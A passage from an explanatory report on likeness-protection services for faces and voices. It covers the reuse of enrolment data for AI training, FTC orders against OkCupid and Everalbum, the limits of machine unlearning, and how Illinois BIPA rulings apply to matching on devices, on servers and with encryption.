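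Persona became the centre of a dispute about government access in February 2026. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers found 2,456 of Persona's files publicly accessible on a server authorised for US government work. The code could run 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists. Discord, which had used Persona, was criticised as a result (Gioino, 2026).

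Persona replied that the files came from an isolated test system with no personal data, that no customer used all the checks and that the company did not work with any federal agency. Its chief executive, Rick Song, told the researcher Celeste that a couple of agencies were interested in verifying remote federal employees, and that the company did not want its technology used for government surveillance. The code is good evidence of what Persona's product can do, but it is not evidence that anyone compared a Discord user's selfie with a government watchlist.

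### Which promises an outsider can check

Operators reply that people consent to enrolment, and that separate databases, deletion and audits prevent the data from being used for other purposes. These are sensible safeguards, but outsiders can check only parts of them.

| Safeguard | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The terms people accept, and later changes to them | Whether staff follow the terms |
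| Separate databases | Almost nothing | Who can open both databases |
| Deletion | Whether the data disappears from the user's account | Backups and other copies |
| Audits | The findings, if someone publishes them | Anything outside the auditor's task |

Large customers can also struggle to oversee the companies that match faces for them. In 2022 the US tax agency, the IRS, changed its $86 million contract with ID.me to require the company to delete selfies and stop one-to-many checks during logins. The House Oversight Committee noted that ID.me would confirm the deletions itself in a quarterly declaration, and could keep data it had flagged as suspicious. According to FedScoop, the IRS now requires selfies to be deleted within 24 hours when people verify themselves without a video call. But in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the IRS had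 not overseen the programme sufficiently, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight*.

An audit also has to check what the data is used for. Persona offers customers copies of its security and privacy certifications on request. Yoti has offered to let universities that criticised it choose an independent cybersecurity reviewer, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti presses universities for evidence, weighs legal action over age assurance paper*. A security review could confirm that thieves can't get into a database, but the database could still be used for a new purpose.

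Software on people's own devices is easier for outsiders to inspect than software on a company's servers. Buchodi and EFF could examine Meta's recognition system because Meta had sent it to phones, and EFF could confirm its removal. If YouTube loaded a new set of templates onto its own servers, outsiders would see no change. Meta's app also included a channel through which the company could have sent names and faces to the app, but Buchodi could not tell from inspecting it whether Meta intended to use the channel.

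A technical limit on other uses would be stronger than a promise. An independent organisation holding the key to the encrypted templates could refuse to match any template without the enrolled person's signed consent, and publish how many matches it had approved. This would protect the data people hand over when they enrol, but not bystanders who appear in the background.

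## Whether enrolment data ends up training AI models

Training reuse means using data collected for protection to build or improve AI models. It is harder to undo than any other new use a likeness service could find for the faces it collects. YouTube could cut off an advertiser it had allowed to use the cook's template, but if it trained a model on her selfie video, deleting the video would not remove what the model had learned from it.

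### Matching models, fake detectors and generators

A company could use the cook's data to improve its matching model. Enrolment data suits this well because the service has already verified whose face it shows. The finished model turns faces into lists of numbers and can't generate images of anyone.

A deepfake detector learns to tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones, so it needs many examples of both. A selfie video that has passed a check for a live person is a reliable genuine example. Researchers often make the fake examples by running genuine recordings through face-swapping software. If a company did the same with its enrolment videos, it would be creating deepfakes of users who had enrolled for protection against deepfakes.

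Training a generator, a model that produces new pictures, video or speech, on enrolment data most directly defeats the purpose of enrolling. The cook signed up to stop strangers from making fake videos of her recommending diet pills, and a generator that had learned her face and voice would help them do it. The danger is greatest if the training data links her face to her name, as a likeness service's records do, because anyone could then type her name and get her face.

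It is hard to keep data collected for recognition from also helping to improve generators. Hwang and colleagues, for example, improved their voice imitations by retraining a text-to-speech system to preserve the features that recognition software uses. A company could likewise use its matching model to score how closely a generator's pictures resemble a real person. The cook's data could then help to improve a generator that had never processed her selfie video.

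### The argument over Google's privacy policy

CNBC's *YouTube's new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (December 2025) reported that YouTube had tied the tool's sign-up form to Google's general privacy policy, which allows Google to use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features". Two specialists in likeness rights, Luke Arrigoni, the chief executive of Loti, and Dan Neely, who runs Vermillio, said they would not currently advise clients to enrol. Arrigoni said that attaching a name to the biometrics of a face could let Google create something synthetic that looked like that person.

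YouTube replied that Google had never used creators' biometric data to train AI models. It said the data served only to verify identity and "to power this specific safety feature". It was considering clearer wording for the form but would not change the underlying policy.

Loti and Vermillio sell services that compete with YouTube's tool, and neither executive offered evidence that Google had trained any model on enrolment data. The sentence they objected to is about public content, so it fits the cook's published episodes much better than a selfie video she sent privately to prove who she is. But their complaint about the form was fair, because people who submit a video of their face shouldn't have to work out which of two documents governs it.

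Broad terms of service can matter in court. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta's messaging services secretly captured users' voiceprints. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found the plaintiff had agreed, when he opened his account, to let Meta use his personal data. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a separate case under Illinois law continues.

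For established creators, public videos are probably a bigger issue than enrolment data. CNBC reports that Google trained its video generator Veo 3 on a subset of the more than 20 billion videos on YouTube. That subset could include several hundred hours of footage of Mikhail Varshavski, the physician known as Doctor Mike, who uses likeness detection to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week.

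The selfie videos would add very little to the footage YouTube already has. If all 3 million creators in the Partner Program recorded 30 seconds each, the total would be 25,000 hours. YouTube receives that much every 50 minutes, at 500 hours of uploads a minute. The verified names are more useful than the footage to someone training a generator. But enrolment could put the face of a teacher who has never posted a video within reach of Google's training teams for the first time.

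### What YouTube's wording promises

YouTube has since made more specific statements. The first three in the table come from its help page as it stood in June 2026, and the last comes from its March announcement about officials and journalists.

| YouTube's statement | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People may let it use their templates "to develop and improve likeness detection models" | This use is optional, and people can stop it at any time | What happens to models it has already improved, and whether a fake detector counts |
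| It will use the selfie video only for verification and setup, unless people expressly agree to the use above | No use in other AI features | How it treats pictures taken from people's uploads |
| Setup data "isn't used to train Google's generative AI models without your consent" | No generator training unless the person agrees | What would count as consent |
| Setup data "is not used to train Google's generative AI models" | Nothing beyond a description of current practice | Whether the practice could change |

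The words "without your consent" may be just legal caution. YouTube describes no checkbox for training generators, and its only optional checkbox is for likeness detection models. If the cook left it unticked, she could reasonably argue that she had agreed to neither use. Google might still one day treat her acceptance of some longer set of terms as consent.

The optional permission covers templates but not the selfie video. Engineers can use templates to choose a better threshold or train a small addition to the model, but they need pictures to retrain the part that processes faces.

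YouTube's help page allows the company to train its algorithms on likeness data from anyone who ticks the box, but only to improve detection. Some accounts leave out this exception, which makes YouTube's promise sound broader than it is. In May 2026, for example, Biometric Update reported that, according to the company, it does not train its algorithms on likeness data.

### Three million photos from a dating site

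The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that in 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, an AI company that develops face recognition, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for large sets of users' photos. The two companies had no business relationship, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with each user's location and demographic details. Clarifai paid nothing for the data, and OkCupid did not restrict how it could be used.

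OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy to share personal information only with certain kinds of business, or after giving users a chance to opt out. Clarifai wasn't one of those kinds of business, and users got no chance to opt out. When some users later asked about Clarifai, OkCupid replied that any suggestion it had released their information was false.

The data was valuable because dating profiles often contain several pictures of the same person in different places, which a matching model needs. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* quotes the original request from Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, who wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this".

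OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas signed a settlement in February 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC filed it in court on 30 March. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars both companies from misrepresenting how OkCupid handles personal data. The order lasts 20 years and requires sworn reports and record-keeping. It does not require payment or deletion, and it does not bind Clarifai. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders, this one does not require the companies to run a compliance programme or notify people.

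Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data. The certification to the FTC therefore did not cover the models.

By then, more than eleven years had passed since the transfer. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, but a face recognition model from 2014 would have been badly out of date in 2026, so deleting it probably did the company little harm.

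In 2021 the FTC had imposed a much stronger remedy on Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had used users' photos to develop face recognition software and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The order required the company to delete those photos, any templates it had made without express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it gained from the data as well as the data itself.

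Everalbum had trained the models itself, so the FTC could order it to delete them. In the OkCupid case, the FTC sued the company that had supplied the photos, and that company did not have Clarifai's models to delete. The same problem could arise if a monitoring firm passed its clients' faces to an AI developer. It would be less of a problem with YouTube, because Google owns both the likeness store and the models that people worry about.

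### Whether a model contains the voices it learned from

Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued in May 2026 to make Google destroy or retrain its voice models. Their case, *Marin v. Alphabet*, relies partly on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint. The claim concerns published recordings, not enrolment data, but it tests what a company would have to do if it had trained a model on someone's voice without permission.

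In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Google trained on their recordings without asking. They say their voiceprints are now "encoded in the parameters" of Google's commercial models, so deleting database entries would not remove them.

The plaintiffs base this on Google's published research. In that research, one program breaks speech into short coded units, called tokens, that preserve details such as the speaker's characteristics. Another model learns to predict the next token, and the plaintiffs argue that its parameters absorb those characteristics. They allege only "on information and belief" that Google built its commercial products the same way.

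This argument has a gap. A model has to learn how voices differ before it can continue a recording in the same voice, but it could learn that without retaining any one speaker's voiceprint. Carol Marin, the broadcaster who leads the case, would have much stronger evidence if the model could produce her voice without being given a new sample of it.

Google asked the court in July to dismiss the case. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, Google argues that the plaintiffs have not specified which of their recordings it used, that natural-sounding speech doesn't prove it made voiceprints, and that the plaintiffs do not allege that anyone would recognise them in its AI voices. The court had not ruled when Kaamel published its summary in August. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google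 also told the judge that it trains on licensed YouTube content. If so, the cook's episodes could matter more to a voice model than any sample she gave at enrolment.

Google's first objection puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because only Google knows what it trained on. The outcome could affect similar suits against Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. A suit over one recognisable voice may be easier to bring. In October a California judge let the former radio host David Greene proceed with his suit over an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

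According to the complaint, Google also requires a recorded statement when a customer wants a synthetic copy of a voice, in which the speaker says that they own the voice and consent to this use. YouTube could remove most of the doubt about "without your consent" by promising to ask enrolled people for equally explicit consent.

### What deletion and retraining can undo

When someone withdraws consent, a company can delete her data and leave it out of future training, but neither step changes a model it has already trained. Suppose a very simple model has one parameter, the average of four people's numbers. If the numbers are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the parameter is 0.75. If the person with 0.9 withdraws and the company deletes her number, the parameter is still 0.75. Retraining on the other three numbers would change it to 0.7.

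The cost of retraining depends heavily on the model. These figures are round numbers for illustration, with processors rented at $3 an hour:

- Matching model: 8 processors for 7 days = 1,344 hours, or about $4,000
- Large generator: 10,000 processors for 60 days = 14.4 million hours, or about $43 million

If 10,000 of a million enrolled people withdrew each year, a service could retrain its matching model every month, leaving out the data of those who had recently withdrawn, for about $48,000 a year. Retraining the generator every month would cost more than $500 million a year, and each run would take two months, so the next would be due to start before it finished.

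Retraining a matching model would also usually make existing templates useless. A service that had deleted its selfie videos to limit the damage from a breach might then have to ask a million people to enrol again.

Unlearning methods aim to remove a person's data from a trained model with less computation than full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, removing one person means retraining one model, which takes about 5% of the work of retraining them all. The saving shrinks as more people withdraw between retrainings. If 27 people withdrew each day, their data would typically be spread over about 15 of the 20 parts, so daily retraining would save only about a quarter of the work.

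Other methods adjust the finished model to weaken the influence of particular data, but they can seem more effective than they are. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested language models that had undergone unlearning with methods meant to keep them useful for other tasks. On average, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge. When the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a common way to make a model smaller, the figure rose to 83%. They studied text rather than faces, but the experiment gives good reason to distrust a company that tests its unlearning in only one way.

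Outsiders can't settle the question from the parameters, either. In the simple model, removing the people with 0.6 and 0.9 leaves an average of 0.75, the same as before. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) made a similar point about neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They argued that a company can support a claim of unlearning only by letting someone audit the procedure it used. Clarifai's statement about its models is therefore very hard to check now.

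Deleting the cook's template protects her much more than even perfect unlearning would, because a matching model can recognise people who were never in its training data. Unlearning matters more for a generator that has memorised her face, but removing the selfie video will make little difference if her public episodes remain in the training data.

An order to destroy a model is therefore most useful as a deterrent. A company that expects to lose a $43 million model has a strong reason to check its permissions before it starts training.

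### The case for letting services learn from enrolled faces

YouTube says that using people's templates helps it build more accurate detection. Accuracy matters most to people whom current systems serve badly, such as older West African women, for whom NIST measured an especially high false match rate. If training on more varied faces lowered that rate, women who had enrolled would see fewer videos of strangers in their review queues, and women who had never enrolled would be mistaken for enrolled people less often.

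Enrolment data could help with this in a way that mugshots can't, because creators appear in their own videos at odd angles and in poor light, as people do in the uploads the system has to search.

But a service can train only on data from people who enrol and agree to that use. If the groups it serves worst are also less willing to trust Google with their faces, the new data could be as unbalanced as the old. To check, YouTube would need to collect another sensitive fact, which group each person belongs to. It could instead pay people from underrepresented groups to provide recordings for training, without asking those who enrolled for protection.

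Enrolment data has a clearer advantage over volunteer data for measuring errors. A thousand volunteers form 499,500 pairs of different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the system would wrongly match about 50 pairs, enough for a rough estimate. At 1 in 100 million, a more realistic target for a large search, a company would need about 14,000 volunteers to expect even one false match. A million enrolled people form about 500 billion pairs, which would produce about 5,000 false matches at that rate.

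Using templates only for such tests would avoid many of the problems with withdrawal. A test measures the model's error rate and need not change its parameters, so the company could delete a person's template and leave her out of the next test. YouTube's current checkbox covers any work to "develop and improve" its detection models, but the company could offer testing and training as separate choices.

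Services that keep templates on people's phones, or can't read the templates on their servers, lose most of these benefits unless people volunteer their data. World already invites users to donate their images for training. This lets people get the protection first and decide about training separately, though a donated image is as hard to remove from a trained model as any other.

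## How courts decide who has collected a biometric

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) regulates how companies collect people's faces and voices, which happens before any dispute about training on them. The law has driven most of the large face recognition disputes in the United States because it lets individuals sue, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026).

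### What Illinois requires before a company takes a face

Three of BIPA's duties matter most to a likeness service:

- Retention policy: a company "in possession of" biometric data must publish a schedule for destroying it. The deadline is when the original purpose has been satisfied or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
- Written notice: before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long.
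- Written release: the person, or someone legally authorised to act for them, must agree in writing.

Suppose the cook lives in Chicago. YouTube already asks her to agree to a biometric search, and its limit of three years after her last sign-in closely follows the Illinois deadline. She might argue that the notice was too vague, but YouTube could fix that. It has a much harder problem with the boy who walks through the background of her video, because his parent would have to sign for him and YouTube doesn't know who he is.

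BIPA applies to a "biometric identifier", defined as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also covers information that is based on an identifier and used to identify a person. It excludes photographs, but courts have consistently refused to extend this exclusion to templates made from photographs. BIPA may therefore cover the template made from the cook's selfie video but not the video itself, even though a thief could do more with the video.

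Courts decide most of these cases by asking whether the data is a biometric identifier, and whether the company has control of the data or only sold someone a tool that creates it.

### Templates that stay on a phone

Apple's Photos app groups pictures of the same person into a People album by making a template of each face, which the courts call a faceprint. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), users alleged that the app stored these faceprints where users could not reach them, and that only Apple could delete the data or turn the feature off. A federal trial judge in southern Illinois decided that these allegations, if true, would mean Apple had "complete and exclusive control", and let the claim proceed.

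An Illinois state appeals court reached the opposite result a year later in *Barnett v. Apple*, which concerned Apple's fingerprint and face unlock. Those plaintiffs also complained that Apple owned the software and kept users from accessing the stored data. The court answered that this argument "equates the product with the company", because the person who sets up Face ID uses the phone as a tool to capture her own face. She could turn the feature off and delete the data, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Apple had saved it on its servers.

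A court could have reconciled *Barnett* and *Hazlitt* on their facts. People choose to set up Face ID, the feature at issue in *Barnett*, and it scans the device's owner. Photos, the app at issue in *Hazlitt*, allegedly scanned everyone in the owner's pictures and offered no way to stop it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, instead preferred *Barnett*'s reasoning in a case whose facts looked more like *Hazlitt*'s.

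That case is *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), decided on 7 August in an opinion by Judge Lee. Samsung's phones and tablets come with a Gallery app that checks each saved picture for faces, makes a template of any face it finds and groups the pictures that match. Owners of these devices sued on behalf of everyone in Illinois whose biometric data Samsung had obtained. They alleged that nobody could switch off the face recognition, and that Samsung alone decided what data the app collected and how it stored that data.

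BIPA doesn't define "possession", "collect", "capture" or "obtain", so the judges looked to their ordinary meanings. Illinois courts had already read possession as having control of something, and the three verbs as ways of gaining control. Samsung therefore had to notify the plaintiffs and get a release from them only if it controlled the templates. The judges could not infer from the complaint that it did. They agreed with *Bhavilai v. Microsoft*, an earlier decision about Windows, that controlling face-scanning software is different from controlling the data it produces.

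The plaintiffs offered two pieces of evidence that data might have reached Samsung. Until September 2021, owners could back up their photos to Samsung's servers, and the plaintiffs inferred that the templates were uploaded too. The court replied that this was "not necessarily so". The plaintiffs also cited the warning in Samsung's privacy policy that the company "may collect" biometrics. The court held that this general warning didn't show that Samsung had collected the Gallery app's data.

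The court compared Samsung to a company that sells a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to cast an image of a person onto paper. An artist who draws portraits with it has captured people's faces, but the company doesn't possess the portraits. The judges admitted that the example might stretch the law. The comparison is also weak on the point that mattered most to the plaintiffs, since an artist decides to draw each face, while the Gallery app makes its templates automatically. But the decision doesn't depend on the comparison, because the complaint never alleged that the templates had left the devices or that Samsung could access, change or use them.

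The decision helps on-device matching a great deal. If an app made the cook's template on her phone, kept it there and gave the developer no access, the developer would probably owe her none of BIPA's duties in a federal court in Illinois. State courts don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit, although *Barnett* supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) warns that a company will probably need a different defence if the data goes to a server or the company keeps access to it.

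Two questions remain open even for data that stays on the phone. The court assumed, without deciding, that Samsung's templates were biometric identifiers, so the case is not authority on that question. It also had no reason to consider software updates. A developer that can't currently read the cook's template might be able to send her phone an update that uploads it. A plaintiff could argue that this ability is a form of control, especially if the developer had used it before.

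### Copies that Apple can't read

The *Hazlitt* lawsuit is still going, now under the name *Doe v. Apple*, and it has become the best test of whether encryption takes a company outside BIPA. On 5 June 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel certified three classes, which lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos' face recognition* gives the definitions, each limited to Illinois citizens:

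- Local Device Class: people whose picture their Apple device had put into a People album since September 2016.
- iCloud Subclass: people whose device had a People album labelled with their name or another identifier, and who used iCloud, Apple's online storage, for photos.
- iCloud Faceprint Subclass: people with newer software and large iCloud photo libraries, from March 2025 onwards.

An appeals court declined to review the certification (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apple Photos Privacy Case Advances, With Up to $32.5 Billion Alleged Exposure*). Apple had already asked for judgment without a trial in September 2025 (MLex, 2025, *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature*). At a hearing on 27 August 2026, Apple's lawyer argued that Photos could not have broken the law because the data used to group faces is fully encrypted once it leaves a device (Swift, 2026, *Apple battles over encryption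 protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*).

Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's request on 30 September. Nobody disputed that Apple had published no retention policy for the feature, given no notice and obtained no written consent, so the remaining issues were identification and control. According to Rijo, the judge ruled that end-to-end encryption does not stop Apple from controlling the data it syncs to its own servers, because Apple can lock, move or delete that data. Whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on people's devices is a question for trial.

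Apple won on one point. The judge removed the "face crops", small pictures that the app cuts out of larger photos, and decertified the class whose claim rested only on them. That class was presumably the iCloud Subclass, since the other iCloud class concerns faceprints. The judge also refused to declare Apple liable, so the plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

The claim about faceprints on devices survived even though the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind Rosenstengel, had ruled for Samsung less than two months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the two cases had reached different stages. The Samsung court looked only at what the plaintiffs had alleged, whereas the Apple plaintiffs had spent years collecting documents and testimony about how Photos works.

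The ruling on encrypted copies makes it less likely that protected templates will free platforms from BIPA. A platform that stored the cook's template in a form it couldn't read could still delete it, and would use it to search every new upload, which is more than Apple does with its encrypted copies. The ruling is also consistent with the retention duty, because a company can destroy data on schedule without reading it. But other judges don't have to follow one trial judge's decision.

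It is harder to decide who has collected a biometric when a template is split between independent organisations. Each organisation has some control over the template, because deleting its share would make the template useless. But a single random share can't identify anyone, and it would be strange to call it a scan of the cook's face. No ruling in the Samsung or Apple cases addresses this arrangement.

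### When a scan can identify someone

In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether matching files counts as scanning faces. Mark Martell had uploaded a photo of himself to X, which checked it for nudity with PhotoDNA. He argued that hashing a picture that contains a face necessarily scans the face's geometry.

The judge dismissed the complaint because a hash may record a whole picture without measuring anyone in it. He or she contrasted this with *Rivera v. Google*, where the plaintiff alleged that Google Photos located her face and recorded its measurements in a template. The judge also held that data counts as an identifier only if it can identify someone, because a business could not otherwise notify that person and obtain consent.

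The judge in *Martell* ruled that the complaint contained too little detail, without deciding how PhotoDNA works. The judge gave Martell two weeks to file a better one, and noted that a hash could be a biometric identifier if the software scanned faces and saved the scans in it. A published formula such as PDQ would be easy to defend on this point, unlike the hashing network that Jain and colleagues secretly trained to recognise one person.

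X also invoked Section 230, a US law that shields online services from many lawsuits, including those over good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. The judge found no case in which this defence had defeated a BIPA claim and refused to apply it at that stage. A likeness service therefore can't assume that its good purpose will excuse it from asking for consent.

Four days after *Martell*, a federal appeals court in California decided *Zellmer v. Meta*. Clayton Zellmer never had a Facebook account, but his friends uploaded pictures of him. To suggest whom to tag, Facebook computed a list of numbers from each face, called a face signature, compared it with the templates of users and then discarded it. Facebook had already paid $650 million to settle claims over the same tagging system. Zellmer lost because, on the evidence before the court, a face signature could not identify him,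 as Facebook had no template of him to match it against.

The court also accepted that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature. Research on template inversion gives good reason to doubt that this is true of face recognition in general. Inversion matters less when a signature exists for only a fraction of a second, since a thief would have almost no chance to copy it.

*Colombo v. YouTube* shows that a tool meant to protect privacy can still lead to an expensive lawsuit. One of YouTube's editing features finds faces in a video so the uploader can blur them, and another looks for faces when suggesting preview pictures. Illinois users alleged that both made face scans without notice or consent. A judge let the case proceed in 2023, a year before *Zellmer*, and YouTube and its owner, Google, later settled. Mealey's *$6 Million Settlement Approved In YouTube Biometric Privacy Class Action*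 (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval to a $6,022,500 settlement.

Face blurring requires locating a face but not identifying the person, so *Zellmer* seems to give YouTube a strong defence. The settlement doesn't establish whether that defence would have worked. The sum is modest by BIPA's standards, since it would pay $1,000 each to only about 6,000 people. Google may have preferred paying it to the cost and risk of litigating further.

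The Apple case could settle the more basic question of whether making a faceprint is a "scan of face geometry", which the parties dispute. Each of Apple's faceprints is a list of 128 numbers. According to the order, the network Apple uses to find faces "does not map the coordinates of the face". Illinois wrote its definition in 2008, when it was natural to picture software measuring the distance between someone's eyes, but modern networks learn which features to use during training.

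If a court accepted that such numbers aren't geometry, BIPA might not cover most current face recognition, including YouTube's templates. That would be surprising for a law meant to regulate this technology. Apple also argues that the People album never determines anyone's identity. Rosenstengel rejected a similar argument early in the case, when Apple said that faceprints stay anonymous unless a user adds a name. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Apple In 'Faceprint' Battle* reports that the judge found Apple's definition of an identifier too narrow. But the September order leaves the question of whether the faceprints can identify people for trial.

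The check before enrolment can also create an identifier. *Martell* describes *Sosa v. Onfido*, in which software made one faceprint from an identity document and another from a user's photo, then scored their similarity. The court held that this was plausibly a scan of face geometry. If a likeness service compares the cook's selfie with her driving licence in the same way, it needs her written release for that comparison, even if it deletes both faceprints a minute later.

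For voices, the statute uses the word "voiceprint", so these cases don't involve arguments about geometry. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer alleged that an automated order-taker extracted the pitch, volume and duration of people's speech and used the data to identify them. The judge found this enough to suggest that McDonald's had collected voiceprints. A transcript of someone's order would be different, because it records the words without measuring the voice.

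A much larger voice case is now before an Illinois state court, where a judge in January 2026 certified a class of people who used Siri, Apple's voice assistant (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*). Apple had between 2.6 million and 3.9 million Siri users in Illinois during the period at issue. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Siri makes voiceprints, just as the plaintiffs in *Marin v. Alphabet* still have to prove that Google's models contain their voices.

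### The boy in the background

No ruling in these cases decides whether YouTube may scan people who never enrolled. YouTube has a much weaker argument than Samsung that it lacks control of the features, because it computes them on its own servers and can use them as it likes. It could reply that it discards the boy's features too quickly to control them. But BIPA sets no minimum time, and its notice duty applies to data that a company collects or stores, which suggests that collecting the data is enough to trigger the duty.

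*Zellmer* is YouTube's best authority on identification, because YouTube's scan of the boy works much as Facebook's scan of Zellmer did. A federal trial court in California would have to follow that decision, but courts in Illinois would not. The Seventh Circuit left the question undecided when it assumed that Samsung's templates were identifiers.

A plaintiff in Illinois would probably contest the meaning of "can". Under *Zellmer*'s reasoning, the boy's features can't identify him while YouTube has no template of him. But they could if someone added one, as Buchodi's test of Meta's glasses app showed. The plaintiff would argue that a scan is an identifier because of what it measures, regardless of what else the company has on file.

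*Martell*'s point about notice helps YouTube here, because YouTube can't ask strangers for consent. But by this reasoning, a platform can scan ten million strangers without getting any signatures, even though an employer must get one from each worker it knows and scans. One could just as easily conclude that a company shouldn't scan people it can't ask for consent.

False matches further weaken YouTube's comparison with *Zellmer*. YouTube's promise to discard data applies when there is no match. If the system wrongly matches the boy's uncle to an enrolled actor, the uncle's video goes into the actor's review queue, and YouTube has a record linking the uncle's face to the actor's name. The uncle could argue that YouTube tried to identify him. YouTube could answer that it didn't identify anyone, because the match was wrong.

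The answer matters far more to YouTube than the wording of its enrolment form does. If Illinois courts required a release from everyone who appears in a video, YouTube could not lawfully search ordinary uploads from Illinois, because it would have to recognise people before it could find out whether they had agreed. Meta's search of suspicious ads would involve fewer strangers but have the same problem.

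### From $20 billion to $100 million

BIPA allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Suppose a company negligently scans 100,000 people 200 times each:

- One violation per person: 100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million
- One violation per scan: 100,000 × 200 × $1,000 = $20 billion

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court counted every scan of a worker's fingerprint as a separate violation. Workers at the restaurant chain scanned their fingerprints to see their pay slips. The company had warned that counting every scan could lead to "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

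Illinois amended the law, effective 2 August 2024, so that a company that repeatedly takes the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation. The amendment didn't specify whether this applied to lawsuits already filed, so a defendant in an older case could still face the $20 billion calculation.

On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, which combined three appeals, that the amendment applies to pending cases. When an Illinois amendment is silent about timing, courts apply it to pending cases if it is procedural but generally not if it is substantive. Illinois treats a change in remedies as procedural. The judges reasoned that the amendment changed how much a plaintiff can recover without changing the rules about unlawful conduct.

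State judges may disagree with *Clay*. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue, and that smaller damages may leave some claims below the minimum amount for federal court. *Clay* could therefore send some older cases to state courts, where its rule isn't binding.

The amendment helps an employer that scans the same workers every day much more than it helps a platform that scans many people. If a million Illinois residents appeared in new uploads and a court found the scans negligent, damages would be $1 billion even if YouTube had scanned each person only once. Plaintiffs in the Apple case have estimated that as many as 6.5 million people could be included. At one violation each, Cities 92.9 puts the possible damages at $6.5 billion or more, and they would reach $32.5 billion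 if every violation were reckless.

Even when violations are counted by person, one person can have more than one. A service that took both a face template and a voiceprint from the cook without a proper release might owe her for two violations, because they are different identifiers. YouTube also builds her template from a selfie video and from her uploads, and a court could treat these as two methods of collection.

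### The five designs under Illinois law

In the table, "holding" means a court has decided the point on similar facts. "Inference" means applying these cases to a design those courts did not consider. *Martell* and *Doe v. Apple* are trial-court rulings, which other courts don't have to follow.

| Design | Is the data a biometric identifier? | Does the company control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment with the platform: people who enrol | Inference: probably yes, unless Apple's argument about geometry succeeds | Inference: yes, because the platform stores and uses the template |
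| Enrolment with the platform: people who never enrolled | Holding in *Zellmer*: no, on similar facts. Undecided for YouTube in Illinois | Inference: probably yes, even if only briefly |
| Matching on the person's own device | Undecided: *G.T. v. Samsung* assumed that it is | Holding in *G.T. v. Samsung*: no, if the template stays on the device and nobody alleges that the maker has access |
| Server templates the operator can't read | Inference: probably yes for a whole encrypted template, doubtful for one random share | Holding in *Doe v. Apple*: yes, for encrypted data on the company's own servers. Inference for likeness services |
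| Matching reported files | Holding in *Martell*: a hash of a photo is not enough without facts showing a face scan | Inference: irrelevant if there is no identifier |
| Proof of which recordings are genuine | Inference: no, because the signature covers the file and measures nobody's face | Inference: irrelevant, unless the issuer of a certificate also scans the signer's face |

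## What regulators and standards require of each design

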